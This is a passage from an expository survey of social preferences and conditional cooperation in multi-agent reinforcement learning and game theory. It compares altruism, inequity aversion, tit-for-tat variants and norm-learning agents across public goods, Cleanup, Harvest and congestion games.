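Backmann and colleagues also give each model a payoff score, which compares its payoff in each round with the best and worst it could have had given what its partner did. In these games, defecting always gives the best payoff and cooperating the worst, so the score is almost exactly 100 percent minus the cooperation rate and adds little to it. GPT-4o-mini scores 24.4 and Qwen-3 scores 91.5.

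Another of their measures shows more clearly what a model loses by subsidizing others. In some games, a run ended early if the model's payoff fell below a minimum. Under the moral descriptions, GPT-4o-mini stayed above the minimum in only 52 percent of the rounds in which its choice could take it below. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 76 percent and Qwen-3 in 100 percent.

### Language models trained on moral rewards

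Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, also trained a language model on the same rewards as the simpler learners. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. They didn't name the game in the prompt, and they called the two moves "action1" and "action2." One version learned from its own payoffs, another from the sum of both players' payoffs, and a third from a penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

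The researchers trained the agents mainly against tit for tat, then tested them against a partner that moved at random. The utilitarian agent cooperated almost every time, whatever its partner had just done. The norm-following agent mostly defected after its partner defected, but almost never after its partner cooperated.

According to the payoff table, an agent that always cooperates with a random partner earns an average of 1.5 per round and gives its partner 3.5. If it instead copies its partner's last move, both earn 2. The norm-following model came close to this second pattern, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. It was not penalized for either defecting against a defector or cooperating with one, and it had learned to prefer cooperation in general by playing against tit for tat. Withdrawing cooperation out of indifference may not be a dependable defense, as the norm-following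 agents that chose exploitative partners show.

The utilitarian model's cooperation may be partly a habit. Tennant and colleagues also tested the models in a game where both players earn the most if both defect. A utilitarian would defect there, but the model kept cooperating. They suggest that it had learned to favor cooperation itself, because cooperating was always the best move in its training game, or that it could not take its partner's previous move into account. In either case, a free-rider would gain from the model even where its reward would have favored another move.

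The version trained on its own payoffs learned to defect against tit for tat, as the selfish learner had in 2023, even though tit for tat returned every defection and steady cooperation would have earned the model 3 per round instead of 1. When the researchers switched such a model to a moral reward halfway through training, it began to cooperate, and in later tests it behaved much like the models trained on moral rewards from the start.

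## What each preference costs when nobody free-rides

In a uniform group, all members have the same preference, so there is no selfish learner to defend against. The cost of a preference is how much less collective return its uniform group earns than a uniform group with the best alternative preference. One agent can get nothing even when the total is high, so the worst-off agent's return also matters.

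In the linear public goods game, altruists lose nothing by their preference if w is above the threshold. Five altruists with w = 0.3 all contribute everything and earn 25 each. Five agents with α = 1 and β = 0.8 can do the same, since neither penalty applies when nobody is ahead or behind. But they may also settle on contributing nothing, which leaves each of them with 10 and the group with 75 less than the possible 125. The pairs of equality-seeking learners that defected together in half of their prisoner's dilemmas had a similar loss.

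In Cleanup and Harvest, agents can also do different jobs, earn rewards at different times and fine one another. Each of these adds losses that the one-round formulas leave out.

### Totals and the worst-off agent

In experiments published in October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues trained groups in both games, with every agent in a group having the same preference. Many of their agents estimate the others' rewards, but the table covers only those that learn from the true rewards. They chose a setting for each preference on three training runs, then trained agents with that setting from scratch eight more times. Every agent saw the whole map.

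| Preference | Cleanup, five agents: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest, seven agents: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Altruism with a fixed angle | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| None (selfish) | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |

In Cleanup, the inequity-averse group collected 566 fewer apples per episode than the altruists, a drop of 37 percent. Its poorest agent got 96 apples, while the poorest altruist got none. In Harvest, the altruists collected 657 apples, roughly three times the selfish agents' total, but one altruist took about 560 of them. The selfish agents stripped the map early and ended up with about 30 apples each. So a designer who cared only about the worst-off agent would choose inequity aversion in Cleanup and selfish agents in Harvest.

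The worst-off agent in Harvest did even better in a control group whose extra term only enlarged each agent's own reward. That group collected 302 apples, and its poorest member ended with 31. A good result for the poorest agent in this game is therefore weak evidence that a social preference is working.

The cost of inequity aversion in Cleanup also grew with the size of the group:

| Agents | Altruists: total | Altruists: poorest | Inequity-averse: total | Inequity-averse: poorest |
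|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 820 | 216 |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 964 | 96 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 345 | 11 |

Mohamed and colleagues selected settings with α = 0 for three and seven agents, so those agents had no aversion to being behind others. That rules out here the explanation they suggest, that a larger group gives each agent more companions to be behind.

Wei and colleagues wrote their paper for a 2022 conference and posted it in July 2026. They trained agents in pairs and made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Their altruists gave both agents' rewards equal weight (w = 1), and they also tested a preference that combines altruism with fairness. The table shows the pair's return per step. The poorer agent's share is derived from the paper's equality measure.

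| Preference | Cleanup: return per step | Cleanup: poorer agent's share | Harvest: return per step | Harvest: poorer agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.18 | 3% | 0.58 | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 30% | 0.43 | 47% |
| None (selfish) | 0.12 | 17% | 0.49 | 50% |
| Combined | 0.31 | 39% | 0.72 | 48% |

In Cleanup, altruistic pairs had a return 42 percent lower than pairs with the combined preference, and inequity-averse pairs had a return 55 percent lower. The evidence is limited, though. The Cleanup figures average ten runs, and the inequity-averse pairs have a mean of 0.14 with a reported standard deviation of 0.60, so they can't be ranked against the selfish pairs. The Harvest figures come from a single run.

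Altruists earned more in total than inequity-averse agents in all four comparisons. The poorest agent did better under inequity aversion in both versions of Cleanup and worse in both versions of Harvest.

### One agent does all the work

Among the five altruists in Cleanup, the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. The altruist's formula doesn't penalize this inequality. Suppose a cleaner with w = 0.25 makes 300 apples grow for the other four. Its subjective reward is 75, although it eats nothing. If it went to the orchard instead, it might eat 50 apples, but the dirtier river might cut the others' total harvest to 50. Its subjective reward would be 50 + 12.5 = 62.5, so it keeps cleaning.

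The agents in the orchard benefit from cleaning without doing any, so they are free-riders in behavior even though they have the same preference as the cleaners. Wei and colleagues call an agent a free-rider if it cleans fewer than 50 times per episode. By their count, each of the ten altruistic pairs and each of the ten selfish pairs had one cleaner and one free-rider.

Whether this division of labor lowers the total depends on the game. In the five-agent game, the altruists still produced more than the inequity-averse agents. In the two-agent game, the altruistic pairs cleaned almost as often as the combined pairs, 0.28 times per step against 0.30, but got only 0.64 apples per cleaning action against 1.03. Part of the reason may be that a full-time cleaner leaves only one agent to pick apples.

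The combined preference avoids the split. It applies this formula to the discounted rewards that each agent goes on to earn:

utility = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight s sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it tolerates inequality. At ρ = 1, the formula is plain altruism, and lower values penalize unequal returns. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, if both agents earn 10, each values the outcome at 10. If one earns 20 and the other nothing, the rich agent values the outcome at about 0.05 and the poor one at about 3.4. An equal-weight altruist values both outcomes at 10, so it is indifferent between them.

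Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten combined pairs, compared with two of the ten inequity-averse pairs. Wei and colleagues then varied one coefficient at a time. Making the agents more altruistic increased the amount of cleaning, but equality fell sharply at the most altruistic settings. Lowering ρ barely changed the amount of cleaning, but the agents divided the work and the apples more evenly.

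Part of the combined agents' advantage over the altruists may instead come from how they were configured. They put 70 percent of their weight on the partner, judged future returns instead of past ones, and had both coefficients tuned to the game, while the altruists had fixed equal weights. Wei and colleagues also report that combined agents tend not to punish free-riders. In a uniform group, this avoids fines.

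Mohamed and colleagues' third game, Escape Room, has five agents that choose on each step between staying put, pulling a lever and standing at a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and if at least three pull together, every agent at the door gets 10. The best possible total is 17 (2 × 10 − 3), which requires three agents to take a loss while the other two gain. Selfish learners earned about zero. Altruists and inequity-averse agents with true rewards both reached 17, so neither preference reduced the group's total, but the same three agents took the loss from pulling the lever in every episode.

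To spread that burden, the researchers gave each agent a record of everyone's returns over past episodes and discounted the gains of agents that had been ahead. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards then shared the role in all eight runs, and the worst-off agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. But the total fell to about 13, because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was. In five-agent groups with the record, each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 percent of the time. If they choose independently, the probability that exactly three pull is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 18 percent, which matches the observed rate.

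### Gaps that make agents stop eating

Inequity-averse agents may leave apples unpicked because the penalty for a lead recurs on every step until the lead fades. With β = 0.05 and running sums that fade by 3 percent per step, eating one apple more than everyone else brings a total penalty of about 1.7. The apple is worth only 1, so the agent does better to leave it, and if all five agents do the same, none of them eats.

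This makes β hard to set. In the simple model of Cleanup, the effective weight also had to exceed 1 before aversion to being ahead could make cooperating worthwhile. A weight large enough to keep agents from exploiting cooperators can therefore also keep them from eating the first apple.

The penalty has another problem in Cleanup, because running sums of past rewards make a cleaner look worse off than it is. Mohamed and colleagues think this is why their inequity-averse agents did badly with true rewards. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating and collected nothing in any tuning run. The researchers had to use a weak penalty instead, which produced the total of 964.

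Adding forecasts of future rewards to each agent's running sum narrows the false gap between agents. Suppose one agent has a running sum of 10 and a cleaner has zero, so the apparent gap is 10. If the first agent is in a nearly empty orchard with a forecast of 2, while the cleaner has a forecast of 8, the gap shrinks to 12 − 8 = 4. A fair-minded agent then has less reason to stop eating.

Five inequity-averse agents with such forecasts collected 1,353 apples, only 12 percent fewer than the altruists. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the poorest got about 250. The two poorest did 51 percent of the cleaning, more than their equal share of 40 percent.

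These agents also estimated one another's rewards instead of seeing them, so two things had changed. The forecasts seem to matter, since they roughly doubled what agents with estimated rewards collected. But the benefit did not carry over to other group sizes. With seven agents, the total was 1,006 with forecasts and 1,069 without. With three, agents that used both estimates and forecasts collected 664 apples, fewer than the 820 that agents with true rewards collected.

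The seven-agent result also casts doubt on how much of the loss the preference causes. Without forecasts, agents that estimated rewards collected 1,069 apples, three times the 345 collected by agents that saw the true rewards. The estimates were almost perfectly correlated with the true rewards in the five-agent game, so they seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. The selected settings also differed, with β at 0.1 for the estimates and 0.03 for the true rewards. These settings were chosen on only three runs, which may account for much of the gap.

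The gain from forecasts disappeared when each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window, because the agents then misjudged one another's prospects and reacted to leads that did not exist. Here is what five agents collected in Cleanup with the small window and no memory of earlier steps:

| Preference | Information about others | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | True rewards | about 1,900 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 573 |
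| Inequity aversion | True rewards and forecasts | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated rewards | 111 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated rewards and forecasts | 0 |

Memory raised the last figure to about 400. The poorest altruist again got nothing. These agents trained longer than those with the full view, so the totals from the two settings are not directly comparable.

Forecasts did not help altruists in Cleanup, even when the whole map was visible. Altruists with estimated rewards collected about 300 fewer apples when they used forecasts. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to forecasts rewarding an altruist for benefits that nobody has produced yet.

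### Fines, and the conflict with the 2018 result

Eating apples can't produce a negative total, so the −1,935 in Harvest must come from fines, each of which removes 51 units. With eight runs, that mean and its 95 percent interval of ±4,576 imply that one run accounts for nearly the whole loss, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. The group in that run must have ended near −15,500, or about 300 fines per episode. The other seven groups combined earned almost nothing, compared with 211 for a single selfish group. In most runs, then, the group earned less than a selfish group because its agents barely harvested or lost what they picked to fines.

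Hughes and colleagues found the opposite in 2018. Aversion to being behind greatly improved results in Harvest, though fines used up a large part of what the group gained. Several differences in setup might explain why the later groups did worse.

The experiments differ in whether an agent can tell whom to fine. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's running sum of rewards. In the later experiments, the true rewards affected only the penalty, and all other agents had the same color on screen. An agent could learn that it was behind but couldn't see who was ahead, which makes it harder to aim fines at those who overeat.

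Retaliation may also matter. In 2018, one envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to improve the outcome, and its targets had no envy to make them fire back. In a group of seven envious agents, each hit puts its target 50 units further behind, which gives it a strong reason to shoot. Retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because groups with more than one enforcer also improved in 2018.

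Hughes and colleagues reported their strongest results from a sweep over α and β, which favors settings that happened to work. Mohamed and colleagues tested their chosen settings on new runs. A setting that collapses in one run in eight would get through all three tuning runs without collapsing about two thirds of the time, so a careful designer could easily select it.

Five million training steps may also have been too few. Wei and colleagues trained for 50,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Their untrained agents often fined each other, but all of them soon learned to stop. More training does not always help, though. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with memory and a small window for 14 million steps in Harvest, and those with one version of inequity aversion ended up fighting each other with beams.

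Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the results in *Fairness over Equality* suggest that the size of the fine matters. Its ten inequity-averse agents outperformed selfish ones in an ordinary Harvest where the beam removed its target for 25 steps instead of fining it.

Wei and colleagues' inequity-averse pair probably did poorly for a different reason. The selfish pair already divided the apples almost equally, so inequity aversion had little to correct. If two agents strip a patch at the same speed, their shares stay equal, and the preference adds no penalty for destroying the patch. An altruist, however, counts the apples that its partner loses later.

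Altruists can also lose reward to fines. In a nine-agent Harvest game, Mohamed and colleagues' altruists with true rewards ended with a total reward of −2,268, and the inequity-averse agents ended with −12,818. Altruists have even less reason to fine others than selfish agents do, so their negative total looks like a failure to learn the behavior their own preference favored.

### Credit for rewards an agent did not cause

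Altruism makes this kind of failure more likely because an altruist's subjective reward changes for reasons unrelated to its own actions. Suppose each of five agents has the same independent chance of eating an apple on any step. For an altruist with w = 1, the subjective reward is the sum of all five agents' rewards, so it has five times the variance of a selfish agent's. The altruist therefore needs about five times as much experience to detect the same effect of its own action. At w = 0.25, the variance is only 1.25 times as large as a selfish agent's.

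Hughes and colleagues give this as one reason not to train every agent on the group's total reward, and add that the problem gets worse with more agents. They also mention the "lazy agent" problem, which arises when an agent can collect a group reward while its teammates do the work. Wei and colleagues list noisy credit as a limitation of their combined preference. Their agents learned slowly, but kept improving until training ended and finished ahead of the others.

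The noise does not always prevent cooperation. In Cleanup, the altruists' total rose from 1,010 with three agents to 2,609 with seven. Inequity aversion is also noisy, because the gap between agents' rewards can change whenever another agent eats. In Harvest with unequal rewards, a large inequity penalty seems to have left some agents unable to learn to eat at all.

### When altruists keep each other in a bad outcome

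Even altruists that learn perfectly can get stuck in a bad outcome. Suppose five players each choose between two facilities, one costing 1 and the other 9, and those who use a facility split its cost equally. At the start, all five use the expensive one and pay 1.8 each.

A selfish player switches alone to the cheap facility, pays 1 and saves 0.8. The rest follow, and the group's bill falls from 9 to 1. An altruist with w = 0.5 also considers the four players it would leave behind. Switching would raise their combined bill from 7.2 to 9, which the altruist counts as a loss of 0.9. That is more than the 0.8 it would save, so it stays, and so do the other four. All five would gain by moving together, but they stay because each decides alone.

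The example is adapted from *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), which proves that the worst equilibrium in such cost-sharing games can cost up to n/(1 − w) times as much as the best outcome. For five players, the limit is 5 times as much if they are selfish and 10 times at w = 0.5. At w = 1, there is no limit, because a player who leaves while the others stay always adds 1 to the group's bill.

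Congestion games have a similar problem. Players choose among facilities such as roads, which get slower as more players use them. In *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010) found that even partial altruism generally makes the system perform worse. They measured this by the price of anarchy, which is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. If delays rise linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy at altruism weight w is (5 + 4w)/(2 + w).

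In a three-player example by Chen and colleagues, full altruists each spend 9 units of time on their routes when 3 would be enough. A player who switched routes alone would save 1 unit but add 1 unit to another player's time. A selfish player would switch, but an altruist with w = 1 has no reason to.

Altruism looks better when judged by the best equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that the cost of this equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the lowest possible cost. Altruism also helps in symmetric load balancing, where every player picks one facility from the same list. The price of anarchy there is 4/(3 + w) if players don't randomize.

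| Altruism weight w | Worst equilibrium, congestion games | Upper limit for the best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium, load balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Altruism widens the range of possible outcomes in these congestion games, and how much harm it does depends on which outcome the players reach. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case limit also applies to players who learn over many rounds, provided that in the long run none of them could have done better with a single fixed choice. The limit does not ensure that these players find a good equilibrium.

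Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, notes that with a very large number of tiny players, such as cars in city traffic, every equilibrium is optimal if everyone is fully altruistic. But if delays rise linearly and not every driver can use every road, a population that is half altruistic and half selfish can face up to 1.5 times the congestion of an entirely selfish one. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study which conditions guarantee that altruists reduce congestion in such a mixed population.

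## Designs that combine concern for others with a response to free-riding

Groups of altruists earned more in total than groups of inequity-averse agents in both Cleanup and Harvest, but a selfish learner can free-ride on altruists indefinitely. An agent with the strengths of both designs would give everything when grouped with contributors, and would stop giving or retaliate when someone free-rides. Wei and colleagues' combined preference doesn't do this, because it depends only on returns and its agents rarely punish. Other designs respond to what kind of player the free-rider is, or to what it has done.

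### Altruism that depends on the other player

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, lets a player's weight on someone else rise with that person's own altruism:

weight on the other player = (own altruism + λ × other's altruism) / (1 + λ)

Altruism ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the player is spiteful. The weight is fixed when λ = 0, as in unconditional altruism, and depends equally on both players' altruism when λ = 1.

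Levine needed λ to explain ultimatum games over $10. When a proposer demanded about $7, 35 percent of responders rejected the offer. With fixed weights, the typical player would need a weight of −3/7 to produce that many rejections. But someone that spiteful would also demand $7 as a proposer, and most people demanded about $6 or less. With a positive λ, less spiteful people also reject the $7 demand, because it shows that the proposer is spiteful. Levine chose λ = 0.45, with 28 percent of people at an altruism of 0.29, 52 percent at −0.22 and 20 percent at −0.9.

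In the five-player game, an altruist with a fixed weight w contributes if w is at least 0.25. When an agent's weights on the four other players differ, they must add up to at least 1 for it to contribute. The table shows what an agent with an altruism of 0.29 does when three of the other players are just like it.

| Fifth player | Fifth player's altruism | Weight on the fifth player | Sum of the four weights | The agent's choice |
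|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another altruist | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.16 | Contributes |
| Selfish free-rider | 0 | 0.20 | 1.07 | Contributes |
| Spiteful free-rider | −0.9 | −0.08 | 0.79 | Withdraws |

Under the rule, the agent stops subsidizing a spiteful free-rider but continues to subsidize a selfish one, the type a designer is most likely to meet. The agent withdraws from selfish free-riders only when there are two of them, which lowers the sum to 0.98.

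Changing the parameter values doesn't help much, because the agent still cares about the three group members who aren't free-riding. An agent needs an altruism of at least 0.25 to contribute in a group of agents like itself, but above about 0.27 it also contributes when one member is a selfish free-rider. Even at λ = 1, that upper limit rises only to 0.29.

The agent also has to work out how altruistic the other players are. Among strangers it can only assume the population average, and by Levine's formula it would then need an altruism coefficient of about 0.46 to contribute in this game. Altruists with a coefficient of 0.29 would therefore give nothing among strangers, even though they would cooperate fully if they recognized one another. Fehr and Schmidt note that once players can learn about one another's types from their moves, the game becomes a signaling game, which may have many equilibria.

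Levine checked the formula against a public goods experiment with four combinations of group size and marginal return. It correctly predicted no contributions in groups of four at m = 0.3. At m = 0.75 it predicted more giving in groups of ten than in groups of four, but contributions were 24 percent of the maximum in the larger groups and 29 percent in the smaller ones. Most contributors also gave only part of what they had, which the linear formula can't explain.

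Charness and Rabin's version, which lowers the weight by a fixed amount after misconduct, is easier to aim at a selfish free-rider. Suppose an agent gives each other player a weight of 0.3, reduced by 0.25 for anyone who gave nothing. With one free-rider, its weights add up to 0.95. It values contributing at 20 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 39.5 and refusing at 25 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.05 × 25 = 39.75, so it stops contributing. Among contributors, it behaves exactly like an altruist with w = 0.3. Any reduction above 0.2 ends the subsidy, and one above 0.5 would also make the agent willing to punish at a cost of 0.2 per unit.

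Once all four contributors have withdrawn, none resumes even if the free-rider reforms, because each still sees three players who gave nothing and its weights add up to only 0.45. Charness and Rabin's model for larger groups partly addresses this problem by evaluating each player's choice in light of how much the others deserved, so stopping in response to a free-rider needn't count as misconduct. They also prove that withdrawing concern doesn't destabilize a cooperative outcome if everyone cares about others at least as much as the group's standard requires. If the standard is very high, though, mutual withdrawal may be the only stable outcome.

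It is unclear how much of this describes people. Fehr and Schmidt report that when Erlei fitted a similar model to games including Charness and Rabin's, the penalty for misconduct played no significant role. They also describe a variant by Rotemberg in which the weight drops abruptly to −1 once the other player seems less altruistic than some minimum. A small change in such an agent's estimate of the other player's altruism could switch it from helping to attacking.

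### Switching between two trained policies

A designer can also leave the preference alone and make the agent's behavior conditional. Tit for tat does this in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a game like Coins, no single move amounts to cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended tit for tat to such games with a method they first circulated in 2017:

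1. Before the game, train one pair of policies on each agent's own reward and another pair on the sum of both rewards. The second pair are unconditional altruists with w = 1.
2. Start with the altruistic policy.
3. When the partner does something that the altruistic policy would not have done, simulate how the game would continue after each of the two actions. Add the partner's average gain from its actual choice to a running debt.
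4. When the debt passes a threshold, calculate how many steps of the selfish policy would cost the partner more than the debt times a safety factor. Play selfishly for that long, cancel the debt and return to the altruistic policy.

The method is for two players because, in a larger group, one contributor's withdrawal may not be enough to deter a free-rider. In the five-player game, a free-rider gains 5 by refusing to contribute once. If all four contributors then withdraw for a round, it gets 10 instead of the 25 it would get under full cooperation. That is a loss of 15, so one round is enough for any safety factor below 3. If only two withdraw, it loses 5 per round, so they need at least two rounds. If only one withdraws, the free-rider still gets 25 and loses nothing, however many rounds the withdrawal lasts.

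In Coins, a pair of learned tit-for-tat agents earned 63 each, compared with 68 for altruists and 2 for selfish agents. Against a defector, an altruist earned 58 less than a selfish agent would have in its place, while a tit-for-tat agent earned only 16 less. A tit-for-tat agent's partner earned 33 more by cooperating than by defecting, but an altruist's partner earned more by defecting.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that permanently stopped cooperating after its partner's first unexpected action. Pairs of these agents earned 2 each, no more than pairs of selfish agents, because Coins can be played in many equally cooperative ways and the agent treated any departure from its own way as a betrayal. Tracking how much the partner gains avoids this problem, because harmless differences add nothing to the total.

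They then trained a selfish learner in Coins against a partner with a fixed strategy. The learner came to take every coin when its partner was an altruist or a selfish agent, but it learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent, and both earned more. This is better evidence that conditional cooperation can teach a selfish learner to cooperate than Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where the learner kept defecting against ordinary tit for tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same test in Pong, but their learning algorithm was too unstable.

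A permanent defector can exploit the agent repeatedly, because the agent returns to cooperation after every selfish phase, whatever the partner did in the meantime. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the safety factor after each offense. The agent also has to see the partner's actions, know what the partner gains from them and be able to simulate the game.

### Judging by one's own return

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) removed most of these requirements. Its agent trains the same two policies but does not observe its partner's actions. Before the game, the agent simulates many matches between two cooperators and between a cooperator and a defector, recording its total reward so far at each step. For each step, it sets a threshold between a poor total from the matches with a cooperator and the average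 total from the matches with a defector. During the game, it cooperates while its total is above the threshold and otherwise plays selfishly.

In a two-player public goods game with m = 0.75 and an endowment of 10, each player gets 15 if both contribute. If only one does, the contributor gets 7.5 and the other gets 17.5. An agent that cooperates only while its average payoff is above 13.5, a fifth of the way down from 15 to 7.5, will withdraw if its partner refuses to contribute in the first round. The partner can then restore cooperation by contributing alone for two rounds, which raises the agent's average to about 14.2. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize."

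They prove that in the long run, a partner that always cooperates gets the full benefit of cooperation, and one that keeps the agent below its threshold earns no more than it would under mutual defection. The agent is less protected in the short run. In this example, after 20 rounds of full cooperation, a partner can refuse for five rounds before the agent's average falls to 13.5.

The rule does much worse in the five-player game. Suppose four agents use it with a threshold of 24, a fifth of the way down from 25 to 20. One free-rider in the first round leaves them with 20 each, so all four stop contributing. Even if the free-rider then contributes in every round, the four get only 15 each per round, and their averages never get back to 24. If just one agent uses the rule, alongside three altruists and a permanent free-rider, it ends up contributing in about one round in five and free-rides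 on the altruists in the rest.

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two methods in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. In a riskier version, the opponent loses 20 with 10 percent probability, so the average loss is the same.

| Strategy | Pong: paired with itself | Pong: loss to a defector | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: paired with itself | Risky Pong: loss to a defector | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
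|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | 23.6 | −12.8 |
| Selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Threshold on own return | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Learned tit for tat | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the threshold agent does as well with its own kind as altruists do with theirs, and it limits its losses against a defector. In the risky game, where luck plays a large part, it notices defectors too slowly, so within 1,000 steps its partner does better by defecting. Learned tit for tat still works as a defense there, but pairs of these agents gain less than half as much over selfish agents as altruists do.

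### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri and colleagues' method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, trains an agent that needs neither the other player's rewards nor policies trained in advance. The agent learns a model of how its opponent will respond to each of its actions. It also learns to estimate the value of its own position, and reverses the roles in that estimate to guess how well the opponent is doing. One policy adds this guess to the agent's own value, which makes it a kind of altruist, while the other subtracts it, which makes it spiteful.

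The agent starts with the altruistic policy and keeps a tally. On each step, it adds the difference between the value it expected from a cooperative opponent and the value it got from the opponent's actual move. The tally never falls below zero. When it passes a threshold, the agent switches to the spiteful policy for a set number of steps, resets the tally and returns to the altruistic policy.

Morri and colleagues paired the agent with a selfish learner in three simple games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2.

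| Game | Altruistic policy only: agent / selfish learner | Agent that switches: total | Two selfish learners: total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 | 2 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 / 3.8 | 7.98 | 4 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 / 8.5 | 16.8 | 14 | 20 |

Without switching, the selfish learner exploited the agent much as it would any altruist. With switching, the selfish learner learned to cooperate almost perfectly in the first two games, although both agents were still learning. This is the clearest case so far of an agent that cooperates fully with its own kind and also gets a selfish learner to cooperate.

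The advantage disappeared in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup where a player hit by the beam is out for five rounds. The switching agent got its selfish partner to clean somewhat more, but it tried to hit the partner about twice as often as the purely altruistic agent did. The pair's total was 16, versus 18 for the altruistic agent with the same partner and 14 for two selfish learners. With five runs each and standard deviations of up to 5, these totals are too close to rank. Because Cleanup rewards a division of labor, an agent that stops its partner from working loses apples too.

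Other work suggests different ways to influence a learner. According to Morri and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) build agents that account for how their partners learn and try to shape that learning. In an earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, agents share their actions and rewards. This mostly prevented a standard learner from exploiting them, but it produced cooperation only when several copies of the agent were in the same game.

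### Learning from the group whom to punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, separate the decision to punish from anyone's payoff, whereas an envious enforcer punishes whoever is ahead. An agent can sanction another whenever the other is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. All agents receive a record of these events, including what the agent with the beam saw before it decided.

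Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a part of its network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of the behavior the agent sees. The designer builds in a motive to punish what the group disapproves of, but the agents learn what that is, whereas Tennant and colleagues wrote a rule into their norm-following agents' rewards. In two collective action problems, groups of these classifier-trained agents free-rode less and earned more per agent.

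If such a group came to disapprove of contributing nothing, it would avoid several mistakes that envy causes. It would not punish a rich player that contributes its share, and it would punish a free-rider that hides its gains or started out so poor that no payoff gap appears. In the five-player game, suppose each of the four contributors takes 2 from a free-rider at a cost of 0.4. The free-rider ends up with 22, less than the 25 it would get by contributing.

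But the group might learn a different rule. Vinitsky and colleagues find that their agents amplify whatever patterns of joint activity arise by chance early in training, and stress that norms can be pointless or harmful. If the four agents learned to fine contributors instead, a player who gave would lose the usual 5 plus 8 in fines, and the group would be stuck at 50.

Counting inaction as approval creates another risk. If one onlooker fines a free-rider and three others in range do nothing, the record contains three approvals and one disapproval. Selfish learners that leave punishment to others could therefore teach the whole group that free-riding is acceptable.

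### Observation, errors and group size

| Design | What the agent must observe | How it treats a possible error | When it forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine's weights | Signs of each player's altruism | Weighs it with other evidence | When its opinion of the player improves |
| Lower weight after misconduct | Each player's contributions | Withdraws at once | When the designer lets the offense lapse |
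| Learned tit for tat | Partner's actions and what they earn the partner | Tolerates small debts | After a calculated number of steps |
| Threshold on own return | Its own rewards | Can mistake bad luck for defection | When its return recovers |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Partner's actions and its own rewards | Tolerates small shortfalls | After a fixed number of steps |
| Learned norms | A public record of sanctions | Shares the group's errors | When signs of the offense fade |

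Levine's agent is the most patient with doubtful evidence. In the example with three fellow altruists, it keeps contributing until it thinks there is at least a 43 percent chance that the fifth player is spiteful rather than altruistic. An agent that lowers its weight after a single refusal has no such margin for doubt, and mistaking one contributor for a free-rider reduces the group's total payoff by 15 in that round.

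Agents that judge by outcomes can blame someone for bad luck, and people make the same mistake. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person chose between two dice to divide some money, one that usually gave an even split and one that usually gave an unfair split. A threshold agent would blame someone who chose the fair die and was unlucky, and the people in the experiment also responded strongly to the result of the roll.

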